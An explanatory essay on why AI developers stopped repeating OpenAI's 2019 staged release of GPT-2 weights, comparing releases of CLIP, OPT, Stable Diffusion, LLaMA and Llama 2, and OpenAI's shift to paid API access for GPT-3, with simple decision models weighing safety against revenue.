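# Why AI developers did not repeat GPT-2's staged release of weights

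## What OpenAI did with GPT-2, and what repeating it would mean

In February 2019, the San Francisco research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a piece of text). At that time, AI researchers who wrote about a new model usually put it online for anyone to download. OpenAI instead published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and watched for misuse between steps. It called this practice staged release and hoped other developers would adopt it. Most developers of later leading language models either kept the model on their own computers and charged for its use, or published it without any such steps.

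### Weights, and who holds them

A language model of this kind is a neural network, a large web of connections, each with a number that sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and people usually measure a model's size by how many it has. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, compares training, the process that sets the weights, to a game of guessing the missing word. The network receives some text from the internet and predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the weights according to whether the prediction was right. Because the text already contains the answer, nobody has to label anything by hand, so the dataset can be enormous.

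Open weights are weights that anyone may download, whatever the licence. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of texts to suit it to some task. A developer that publishes weights and later regrets it cannot recall the copies.

The main alternative to releasing weights is an API (application programming interface), through which customers send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Shevlane's example is Uber, which can build Google's navigation into its own app without seeing the algorithm behind it. A developer with an API can monitor what customers ask for and cut some of them off. It can also start with a few trusted customers and let in more over time, which is called staged access. People now often call this "staged release" too, which is confusing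 because a developer can withdraw access to an API but cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of the earlier GPT model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. The model beat previous records on several language tests without being trained for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, against a previous best of 63.7% (people score above 92%). It did much worse than specialised systems on translation and summarisation.

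The surprising part of GPT-2 was the text it generated. In OpenAI's best-known sample, staff supplied two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story, naming the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and adding an evolutionary biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who was exploring the mountains with companions. It also gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI reported that the output was reasonable about half the time on topics common in the training data, and worse on technical ones. The text sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

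A success rate of one half is poor for a product but may be good enough for a spammer, who can throw away the failures. OpenAI's list of feared uses included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and phishing. Its staff had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate new ones with a chosen star rating. People could already write all of these things by hand, but the general worry was that a model anyone could steer would make them cheap to produce in bulk.

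### The four releases

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Dataset of outputs from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, draft agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Detector for GPT-2 text |

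(OpenAI at first labelled the three smaller models 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI had all four models in February but held back the larger ones, calling this decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It said it was not sure the decision was right and would discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not promise to publish the rest. Shevlane at first saw the arrangement as a partial release. OpenAI added the term "staged release" to its post only in May, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models so that people have time to study each one and its effects. Shevlane treats this as a clarification, whereas MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had revised its stance, and the February text is consistent with both accounts.

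By August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model "in a few months" unless its research partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It published the full weights in November. Other groups had by then released larger models, so the last delay no longer kept such models scarce, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give the research community a test case of a complete staged release.

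OpenAI's control over GPT-2 came from the timing of the release, not from its licence. OpenAI used a standard permissive licence and added a line asking people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label its output. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce the licence, and a member of OpenAI's policy team told him that licences have little practical force against, say, an authoritarian government.

### Why OpenAI's staff wanted it

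Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including OpenAI staff whom he quotes under pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior employee, recalled that people at the company spent 2018 playing with GPT-2 and asking others whether "deep fakes for text" were worth worrying about. Some told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he was in an airport using the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He was startled by how good it had become and posted the samples to colleagues, noting how many tries each had taken.

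Fear of misuse was one motive, but Cameron also described the decision as symbolic. He expected progress to speed up, and thought that if researchers did not start changing their publication habits while the idea still seemed a joke, they would not be ready five years later, when it mattered. OpenAI had already said in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and some of its staff had co-written a report that year in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication. One of those co-authors told Shevlane that it is easier to talk about norms than to do something about them.

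If OpenAI's aim was to practise, it hardly matters whether GPT-2 was dangerous. A fairly harmless model might even be the best one to practise on. But that aim fits poorly with OpenAI's announcement, which gave fear of misuse as the reason, and the mismatch left outsiders to guess how frightened OpenAI was.

In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues read it and concluded that Google was close behind and would not do anything unusual about release. They wanted to act first and frame the discussion.

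Cameron gave at least some of these recollections in 2020, when the release was over and he had reason to present it as foresight. But OpenAI already wanted to change norms in February 2019, when it wrote that the field would eventually have to face the question of what to publish. The story about Google is not especially flattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it.

### What staging needs in order to work

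A staged release is meant to gain time and produce knowledge. Whether it can do so depends on four conditions, only some of which the developer controls.

*The capability has to be new and risky.* Shevlane calls the difficulty of establishing this the identification problem. AI research mostly advances in small increments, so it is hard to identify one model as the point where the danger begins. One researcher mocked OpenAI on Twitter, noting that GPT-2 had improved a standard measure of prediction by 0.8 and adding, "So it's dangerous now." Shevlane nonetheless considers GPT-2 an unusually good candidate, because the field was only just becoming able to generate text this coherent. Requiring novelty also excludes some risks from the argument for withholding a model. A government could use language models to monitor what its citizens write, but Google had already released a model, BERT, that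 was about as good as GPT-2 at classifying text, so withholding GPT-2 would have done almost nothing to prevent surveillance.

*A staged release requires that nobody else offer an equivalent model in the meantime.* Replication means that someone other than the original developer trains a roughly equivalent model. The replication window is the time between a model's announcement and the day someone else makes equivalent weights available to download. Its length depends on how many groups can afford the computing power for training and whether they choose to wait. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, and claimed only that its approach would initially limit how many did. Shevlane puts the window for GPT-2 at about four to seven months, shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to complete its release.

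*The intervals between releases have to produce evidence.* Shevlane reads staged release as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, in which society learns what a technology does only once it has spread too far to be undone. Publishing a weak version first is meant to let society learn sooner and to slow the spread. OpenAI looked for signs of real-world misuse and gave four university research groups early access to larger versions, to study disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of generated text. This was a lot of work for a small team, and in April 2019 a colleague alarmed Cameron by pointing out that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

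A period without misuse after one release is also only modest evidence about the next release, and the bigger the jump in ability between the two models, the weaker that evidence is. The small model is safe to publish because it is weak, but a weak model may attract no misuse because it isn't much use to anyone. OpenAI acknowledged something close to this in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse but expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

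*The developer has to be willing to act on what it learns.* In May, OpenAI said its decision to publish the 355-million-parameter model took into account how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others might replicate it, how people had used the model already released, and how strong the demand was for harmless purposes. But every stage went ahead, so outsiders never found out whether a bad result would have stopped one. Evidence did influence OpenAI in favor of release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the final version. This asymmetry seems hard to avoid, because holding back achieves little once others publish something comparable, while a reason to stop has to come from research that may take longer than the interval between stages.

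### What would count as a repeat

Plenty of ordinary practice looks like staged release from a distance. Companies bring out models in several sizes, and they hold things back for all sorts of reasons. A later release repeats what OpenAI did with GPT-2 if it passes four tests:

1. The developer publishes weaker weights while a stronger version already exists. A company that publishes a small model in spring and trains a bigger one by autumn has merely published what it had.
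2. The developer gives risk as its reason for waiting. Unfinished engineering does not count, and neither does commercial advantage.
3. The developer uses the interval to gather evidence about harm.
4. The developer intends to publish the full weights in the end.

The test about risk uses the reason a developer states, because outsiders can check that but can seldom check the real reason. OpenAI's own motives were mixed.

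The strictest requirement is that the developer intends to publish everything, and GPT-2's release did not clearly meet it at the start. If OpenAI had stopped after February, it would have made only a partial release with a warning. The requirement is still worth keeping because it distinguishes staged release from staged access. A developer that gradually gives more customers access to its API may name the same risks and look for the same evidence, but it never gives up control of the model, so it never has to decide whether the world is ready for that.

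Partial matches can also be informative. A developer that does everything else on the list but never intends to release the weights has found a different way to manage the risk, a better way to earn money, or both. A developer that releases a model in stages without mentioning danger may have seen none, or may have seen what happened to OpenAI and preferred to keep quiet.

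## The releases from 2021 to 2023 that came closest to a repeat

OpenAI repeated the practice once, with CLIP, an image model it announced in January 2021. CLIP takes a picture and a list of captions and estimates which caption fits best, but it does not generate pictures or text. A user can type in any labels ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and get a working image classifier without training anything.

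### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on CLIP, covers a family of models, so OpenAI already had the stronger ones when it released the weaker ones. It released two of the smaller models in January 2021, then two more, another two in July 2021, two in January 2022 and the last one in April 2022. The transformer versions, which use the same broad type of network as GPT-2, range from about 150 million to about 430 million parameters. The paper's main results came from the model that OpenAI released last, so outsiders waited fifteen months for it.

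OpenAI also called this a staged release, as it had with GPT-2. The model's fact sheet, or model card, in OpenAI's code repository attributes the second batch of versions to a "staged release process". The claim that nobody repeated the GPT-2 experiment must therefore be limited to leading language models.

It is harder to tell how fully CLIP's release repeated GPT-2's, because OpenAI was much less forthcoming about CLIP. OpenAI's *Model Card*, as Hugging Face (a website that hosts models) reproduces it with changes, doesn't name a danger that justified each wait, or a finding that would have stopped the next step. It does warn that OpenAI did not develop CLIP for general deployment, and that anyone who wants to deploy such a model should first study how it behaves in that particular setting.

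OpenAI did publish research on harm while it was still holding versions back. In August 2021, between the third and fourth steps, it published *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), a study of the model's biases and possible misuses. One worry was that CLIP lets non-experts build image-recognition systems, including ones for surveillance. The study also showed that the model's biases change with the labels the user supplies. In one trial, adding the label "child" made CLIP much less likely to put photographs of young people into categories related to crime or animals. A developer can't find this sort of problem by testing one fixed product, because every user writes a new list of labels, so the researchers asked the wider community to help explore it. That is a decent argument for publishing something early and observing the results, but OpenAI never reported that the findings affected the timing of the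 later steps.

Meanwhile, outsiders were working on copies. *OpenCLIP* (2021), an independent program for training models of this kind, was released on 28 July 2021. Its developers said it matched the accuracy of the originals when trained on the same data. The first release was a 2.5-megabyte code package, far too small to contain a trained model, and OpenAI had not published its training data. The German non-profit LAION and its collaborators collected a public substitute and trained several CLIP models on it, using between 128 and 400 high-end processors at a time. The largest OpenAI design they reproduced was ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had published in January 2022. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes this work, appeared that October, six months after OpenAI had finished its own release. So a rival's copy doesn't seem to have forced OpenAI to release its models, though good public code may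 have made waiting seem less worthwhile.

### OPT

Among language models, OPT, from Meta's AI research division, came closest to a repeat. Meta built it to imitate GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API. OPT has nine sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The paper *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest roughly matched GPT-3 on most of the standard tests tried.

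On 3 May 2022 Meta published the weights of the seven smallest OPT models, up to 30 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) listed the 66-billion-parameter model as "to be released soon", and it was public by June. Meta gave no safety reason for this short delay, which was probably just time to get the files ready. For the 175-billion-parameter model, researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for a copy, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said it restricted access to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

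In a fuller explanation, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before anyone deployed such systems commercially, which they thought was premature. When given the opening words of a passage to continue, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than either GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and the team wrote that it was trivial to find prompts that bring out bad behaviour. They knew of methods that reduce toxicity but decided against using them in this first release because the goal was to replicate GPT-3. They also hoped that sharing the model would save other laboratories from repeating the training, which they estimated had emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, against 500 for GPT-3.

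Meta's decision to hold back only the largest model is odd. The company trained all nine models on the same data, so there is no obvious reason to expect the 66-billion-parameter model to behave much better than the 175-billion one. The case for holding back only the largest has to rest on its greater capability. But Zhang and colleagues pointed to evidence that abrupt jumps in ability can occur in models far smaller than 175 billion parameters. They meant this as a reason for researchers to study a range of sizes, but it is also a reason to doubt that parameter count, which OpenAI used to stage GPT-2's release, is a good guide to which model to withhold.

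Meta then widened access step by step. *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (Meta AI, 2022) reports that by 26 July 2022 the company had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 organisations and other applicants in 49 countries, or about one in seven if each request counts once. Meta prioritised applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their intended research in detail. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. Meta said it would keep adjusting this approach based on researchers' feedback before considering access for uses beyond research.

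Meta did not go on to release the weights of its 175-billion-parameter model for general download, and it did not announce any finding that had persuaded it to withhold them.

OPT doesn't fit neatly into either staged release or staged access. Meta chose its users one at a time, as an API provider might, but each received a complete copy of the model, so the screening had to work the first time. If one of the 668 users was careless, Meta could do little beyond complaining about a breach of the licence.

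### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) discusses this weakness in general terms. Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and had since moved to Hugging Face. Her paper sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and says a developer can screen people at most of them. But she called screening unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share with colleagues in the same circles and the developer can't monitor whether someone lends a password or forwards the files. She still thought screening had some value as a barrier.

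Solaiman's example of a staged release that went wrong is Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Its developer, Stability AI, first offered it as a hosted service in August 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. She wrote that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

Stability AI planned to restrict the weights only briefly. It announced a release to researchers on 10 August and opened the weights to everyone on 22 August, so the leak can have shortened the restriction by days at most. Even without the leak, there was hardly time to learn anything, since Solaiman estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. She counts Stable Diffusion as an attempt at staged release because the company moved from restricted to more open access. But Stability AI released the same model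 throughout and changed only who had access to it, whereas OpenAI had started with a weaker GPT-2.

(There is a small link back to CLIP here. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used a part of ViT-L/14 to interpret the user's words. An image generator that anyone could download was thus partly built from weights that OpenAI had released in stages seven months before, and *Evaluating CLIP* had been mostly about classification.)

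The better-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA, a language model announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes (7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters). As with OPT, researchers had to apply for access and the licence excluded commercial use, but this time they had to apply for the small versions too. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to a file-sharing download of all four. Meta sent some takedown requests and carried on approving applications, though by then people could get the models without applying.

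LLaMA leaked quickly, while OPT-175B, which Meta gave to hundreds of organisations, caused no comparable scandal. The difference may be mostly luck, but another likely reason is size. In the OPT announcement, Meta AI advertised that its software could run the 175-billion-parameter model on "only" 16 data-centre processors, a modest number for a laboratory but far more than a hobbyist could get. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests, and within about a week of the leak an enthusiast had the 7-billion-parameter version running on a laptop. Because ordinary people could use a leaked copy of LLaMA, there was more reason to pass one on and there were many more people to receive it.

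The number of recipients matters too, and some arithmetic gives a feel for how much. Suppose each recipient independently has a probability $p$ of letting the weights out. Then with $n$ recipients the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, an invented and perhaps optimistic figure, then the chance of a leak is 0.4% with four recipients, the number of university partners OpenAI had for GPT-2. With 668 recipients, it is 49%. The real risk would be higher, since dozens of people at a single approved organisation may have access to the files.

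An interval between stages is only useful if enough people examine the model, and many kinds of study require the weights. But each additional person who has the weights makes it a little more likely that a leak will end the interval early. GPT-2's design partly avoided this trade-off by giving the public a weaker model to study and only a handful of partners the stronger one. Meta gave every approved LLaMA applicant the full model, so once one copy leaked, there was nothing left to withhold for a later stage.

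Later accounts tend to omit that Meta restricted access to LLaMA. Meta's own paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) counted it among the "public releases" of language models less than five months after the leak. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) described it as open-source with a non-commercial licence. Both descriptions are fair about the weights' eventual availability, but they leave out the leak, and a reader who relied on them would conclude that Meta had never tried to control the model.

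### The missing Llama 2

Meta published Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, in July 2023 without screening applicants, and this time allowed commercial use. It trained models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and published all but the 34-billion one. The *Llama 2* paper says in a footnote that Meta was delaying that model because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red-teaming a model means trying to make it produce harmful output before outsiders do.

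Meta appears to have withheld the weights of the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for a safety reason. According to Touvron and colleagues, that version took about a million processor-hours to train, nearly a third of the total for the family. But withholding it makes no sense as a stage in a release, because the 70-billion version was already public and, if danger grows with ability, more dangerous. The larger model did better on all the groups of tests they reported. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, it scored 68.9 against 62.6 for the 34-billion version.

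The most likely explanation is the one in the footnote. Testing takes staff, and one of the four models wasn't ready by the date Meta had set. That model may also have performed worse than Meta hoped. It scored 24.2 in mathematics, below the 13-billion-parameter model's 28.7, although Touvron and colleagues did not connect this to the delay.

"Delaying" suggests that Meta meant to publish the model eventually, but it never released the general-purpose version. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?*, a review from May 2024, still listed only the other three sizes. On 24 August 2023, however, five weeks after the Llama 2 launch, Meta published Code Llama, a set of models for programming. One of these was the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 with further training on code, so a close relative of the withheld model was available to anyone. Meta did not publish test results that would explain why it released this model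 but not the original, which it may no longer have needed by then.

Holding back one whole model until testers have finished differs from staged release, and the practice lasted longer. OpenAI did much the same in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

### How the cases score on the four tests

| Release | Weaker weights out while a stronger version existed? | Risk as the stated reason? | Interval used to study harm? | Full publication intended? | How it ended |
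|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2021–22 | Yes | Implied by the term "staged release" | Yes, with no visible effect on timing | Apparently | All versions public after 15 months |
| OPT, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly, by approved researchers | Only as a possibility | Largest model stayed on request |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | No, same model throughout | Unclear | Hardly, in 12 days | Yes | Leak and official release in the same month |
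| LLaMA, 2023 | No, same terms for all sizes | Yes | Partly, for one week | No | Leak of all four sizes |
| Llama 2 34-billion, 2023 | No, a stronger version was already out | Yes, unfinished safety testing | Planned | Apparently | Never published, except as a model for code |

A few of these entries are debatable. Someone who infers more from the CLIP model card than it states could give CLIP four passes. "Partly" is a generous rating for OPT and LLaMA, because Meta hoped outside researchers would find problems but did not make any further release depend on what they found.

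Many other series of models from these years look staged from their release dates alone. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, published language models of 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion that June and 20 billion in February 2022, but it released each one when its training was finished. The 66-billion-parameter OPT also came out once it was trained. With CLIP and the 175-billion-parameter OPT, by contrast, the developer had a finished model and had already reported how well it performed, but still kept it from the general public.

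If the claim covers only leading language models, OPT is the only serious challenge to it. Meta published the weaker weights, cited misuse as a reason for restricting the strongest, and let researchers look for problems. To repeat GPT-2's staged release in full, it would also have had to decide whether to release the 175-billion-parameter model to everyone. Nine months after OPT came out, Meta had a model less than a tenth of that size that it rated above GPT-3 on most tests, and a week later that model was on 4chan. After that, a general release of OPT-175B would have made little difference to almost anyone, so Meta no longer needed to make the decision.

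## The move to paid access through an API with GPT-3

OpenAI published the last of the GPT-2 weights in November 2019. Seven months later, it announced that outsiders could use GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an API. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it on about 50 times as much text.

GPT-3 also suited a paid service better. As Shevlane explains, a user could set it a task with a description and an example or two. One prompt in the GPT-3 paper contains an instruction to translate into French, the French for "sea otter", and then the word "cheese", which the model should follow with "fromage". The same model could correct grammar or answer trivia questions, though it generally did worse than specialised systems at reading comprehension. OpenAI could therefore sell access to the model and let customers decide what to build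 with it.

### From internal tool to product

The API started as a convenience for OpenAI's own researchers, probably in early January 2020. "Cameron", the senior employee who had posted the fake Brexit news to his colleagues, told Shevlane that staff had earlier turned GPT-2 into a chatbot on Slack, an office messaging service. They noticed that they learned more about a large model when more people at the company played with it, and an API would make that easy for everyone. Fairly soon some of them thought the API might be good enough to sell. Cameron said that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave it "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that showing Microsoft it could do so would help the relationship.

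Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, midway through the GPT-2 release. In its announcement of the investment, quoted in the TechTalks article *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product*, OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, but eleven months later it had a product, the API.

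OpenAI was interested in earning revenue before it released GPT-2 or made its deal with Microsoft. Some of the evidence comes from a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, a co-founder who later left. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an August 2018 document for investors that summarised OpenAI's planned revenue and how it might commercialise its technology. In May 2016, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI might generate revenue one day.

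| Date | GPT-2 weights published | OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | | Terms for investors in a planned for-profit company |
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | |
| March 2019 | | For-profit company with a cap on investors' returns |
| May 2019 | 355 million | |
| July 2019 | | $1 billion from Microsoft |
| August 2019 | 774 million | |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | |
| January 2020 | | Internal API |
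| May 2020 | | Microsoft's supercomputer for OpenAI, then the GPT-3 paper |
| June 2020 | | API opens to approved outsiders |
| September 2020 | | Licence of GPT-3 to Microsoft |

OpenAI published the two largest versions of GPT-2 after Microsoft invested, so it did not simply take the money and stop publishing weights. But it gave up very little by releasing them, because it had nothing on sale that free weights could undercut. By the time it had to decide about GPT-3, it had a product on sale that they could undercut.

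Cameron's account is believable partly because it is a little awkward for OpenAI, which preferred to talk about its mission. His word "slight" is harder to believe, because the company would soon need a lot of money.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could benefit from the weights, whereas a small business could afford an API. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could start with a few users and broaden access over time, but could not adjust access to published weights that turned out to be harmful.

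Running costs are a good reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have offered the API and also released the weights, since a small business that can't run GPT-3 loses nothing if a university downloads it. The other two reasons, revenue and misuse, do require the developer to keep the weights, because a free copy would compete with the paid service and would not be subject to its rules. When OpenAI (2024) retold this history to a US government agency consulting on open weights, it quoted those two reasons and left out running costs.

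The misuse reason needs some defence, since OpenAI had just finished publishing GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The best justification for being stricter with GPT-3 is that it was far more capable. Shevlane notes that human readers were generally unable to tell its fake news articles from real ones. The lack of strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused gave little reassurance about that ability.

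The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the API would begin with a free two-month trial for invited users, including Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI still expanded access gradually, but it now gave a strong model to a few people and then let in more, instead of giving everyone a weak model and then stronger ones as it had with GPT-2.

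### What an API can do that staging cannot

After OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2, it had to search the internet for signs of misuse, because it had no record of what people did with the model on their own computers. With an API, the developer can scan what customers type and what the model returns.

OpenAI also reviewed each application before it went live. Reviewers asked what the application was for, who would use it and how its builder planned to deal with misuse. They were most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. A builder could make such an application safer, for example, by limiting the length of the text or having a person check it.

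OpenAI could cut off API customers who broke its rules, and it named spam, harassment, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign) as grounds for doing so. With GPT-2, it could only ask users in the licence to behave responsibly.

The developer can also forbid one use, permit another and reverse both decisions a month later. Shevlane regards this as the API's main advantage for reducing risk, because the developer can restrict dangerous applications without withholding the whole model. It also lets the developer start with less evidence. The shortage of research that had alarmed Cameron in April 2019 was so serious because OpenAI could not undo a mistaken release.

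"Robin", a member of OpenAI's policy team whom Shevlane interviewed, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Robin thought that a lab that spends millions of dollars training a model and then uploads the weights gives up its only chance to shape how people use the model.

The API also eased a problem from 2019, when OpenAI had to trust researchers with a copy of the full GPT-2 if they wanted to study it before its release. Researchers can send questions to an API without holding the weights, but this limits what they can study because they can't look inside the network. The developer also still decides who gets access, so the control that lets it shut out spammers also lets it choose who examines the model and for what purpose. In September 2020, OpenAI said it had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme, was starting with a very limited number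 and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

An API also lets the developer charge for access. By May 2022 OpenAI's prices ranged from a tenth of a cent to seven cents for about a thousand words, depending on the version of the model. Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, thought these prices undermined the safety case for withholding the weights. The fear was that published weights would make misinformation cheap, but he suggested that it was already cheap at a cent for 10,000 words. OpenAI could monitor customers and remove bad ones, but then it would face the same difficulties as any social network that moderates posts.

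Giansiracusa is right that the price would not stop anyone, so everything depends on whether the developer can recognise misuse. That will often be hard. A request for twenty enthusiastic hotel reviews looks much the same whether it comes from a fraudster or from someone testing a spam filter. Some misuse does show up, though. In its 2024 account, OpenAI reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using two of GPT-3's successors. It argued that this would have been impossible with published weights, since the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. (A hacker who loses an account can still try another company.)

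The API's controls work only if people can't get an equivalent model without them. OpenAI was luckier in this respect than with GPT-2, as no open copy of GPT-3 had appeared by February 2022.

### Microsoft's copy

OpenAI shared the weights with one outsider, Microsoft, which announced on 22 September 2020 that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 (Microsoft, 2020). OpenAI (2020) omitted the word "exclusively" from its own notice that day and assured customers that the deal would not affect their access. Many readers found the two announcements hard to reconcile, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) put "exclusively" in quotation marks.

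Musk complained publicly that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 seemed like "the opposite of open". In October 2020 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a private message that later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. He wrote that Microsoft had received a copy of the model for use in its own products, while OpenAI remained free to offer it to everyone else through the API. The exclusivity therefore applied to the weights. Altman added that OpenAI could not come close to matching DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the way to get them with the least compromise.

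In The Verge's account of the exchange, Altman did not mention misuse. He may have picked the argument most likely to work on Musk, who had told him in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" to matter at all beside DeepMind. Even so, the reason he gave privately for why one company had the weights and the public did not was financial.

The licence also made it harder for OpenAI to publish GPT-3 later. Even if the contract allowed it, Microsoft would hardly have welcomed the free release of a model it had just licensed exclusively, and OpenAI wanted further investment from Microsoft. According to Gizmodo, Altman told Microsoft in February 2021, during negotiations over another investment, that he hoped to earn the company "a bunch of money" quickly. OpenAI had no such partner expecting a return on GPT-2 itself.

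The trial did not settle whether OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private because it feared misuse or because it needed money. Musk's lawyer argued that $13 billion from Microsoft between 2019 and 2023 had let OpenAI's leaders enrich themselves while failing to open-source their technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI. Its lawyers had argued that Musk knew of and supported the plans for a for-profit company and then sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury could accept that argument without deciding why OpenAI withheld the weights.

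### A small decision model

A simple calculation helps to separate the two motives. Suppose a developer has a finished model and cares about the public. Let $V$ be the value of letting everyone use it, $p$ the chance that it is dangerous, and $H$ the harm it does if so. If the developer publishes the weights at once, the expected result is

$$V - pH.$$

If it publishes in stages, it pays a cost $c$ for the delay, but there is a chance $q$ that the early stages reveal a danger in time. In that case the developer withholds the full model, so the public gains nothing from it and loses nothing. The expected result is

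$$(1-p)V + p(1-q)(V-H) - c.$$

The first term covers a harmless model, and the second covers a dangerous one that the stages failed to expose.

With the invented values $V=10$, $H=100$, $p=0.05$, $q=0.5$ and $c=1$, publishing at once yields $10-5=5$ and staging yields $9.5-2.25-1=6.25$, so staging is better.

An API needs three more numbers, equally invented. Suppose it preserves only 70% of the value, because some people can't get access and others need the weights. Suppose it gives the developer a chance of 0.8 of catching a danger before it does harm, and that it earns revenue worth 3. The result is

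$$0.95 \times 7 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \times (7-100) + 3 = 8.72.$$

Without the revenue it is 5.72, which is worse than staging. Revenue can therefore decide how the options rank, even for a developer that takes the danger seriously, and any amount above 0.53 would be enough.

The calculation slightly understates the API's value because it assumes that a developer who detects a danger shuts down the whole service. If the developer could block only the dangerous use, the API would yield 6 without revenue, which is still less than staging.

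The results depend heavily on how likely the danger is:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish at once | Staged release | API without revenue | API with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.00 | 8.45 | 6.74 | 9.74 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 6.25 | 5.72 | 8.72 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 3.50 | 4.44 | 7.44 |

Without revenue, staging is best only when the chance of danger is between about 2% and 7%. Below that range the delay isn't worth it, and above it the developer should prefer the tighter control of an API. When revenue is included, the API ranks first in every row. The exact limits mean nothing because the inputs are made up. But staging is likely to be a middle option whatever the inputs, suited to a developer who is worried enough to delay release but not enough to keep control permanently.

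OpenAI's motives are hard to infer from its move from staged release to an API. A developer with no interest in money would have made that move if it thought GPT-3 was more dangerous than GPT-2. A developer that thought the two models equally dangerous would also have made it if it had found a way to charge for access.

The API's revenue comes from its customers, so the developer's gain is their loss, and the two mostly cancel out for the public. At a 5% chance of danger, then, the developer does best with the API, while the public might be better off with a staged release. OpenAI would presumably answer that it spends the money on things the public needs, such as safety research.

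### Weighing safety against money

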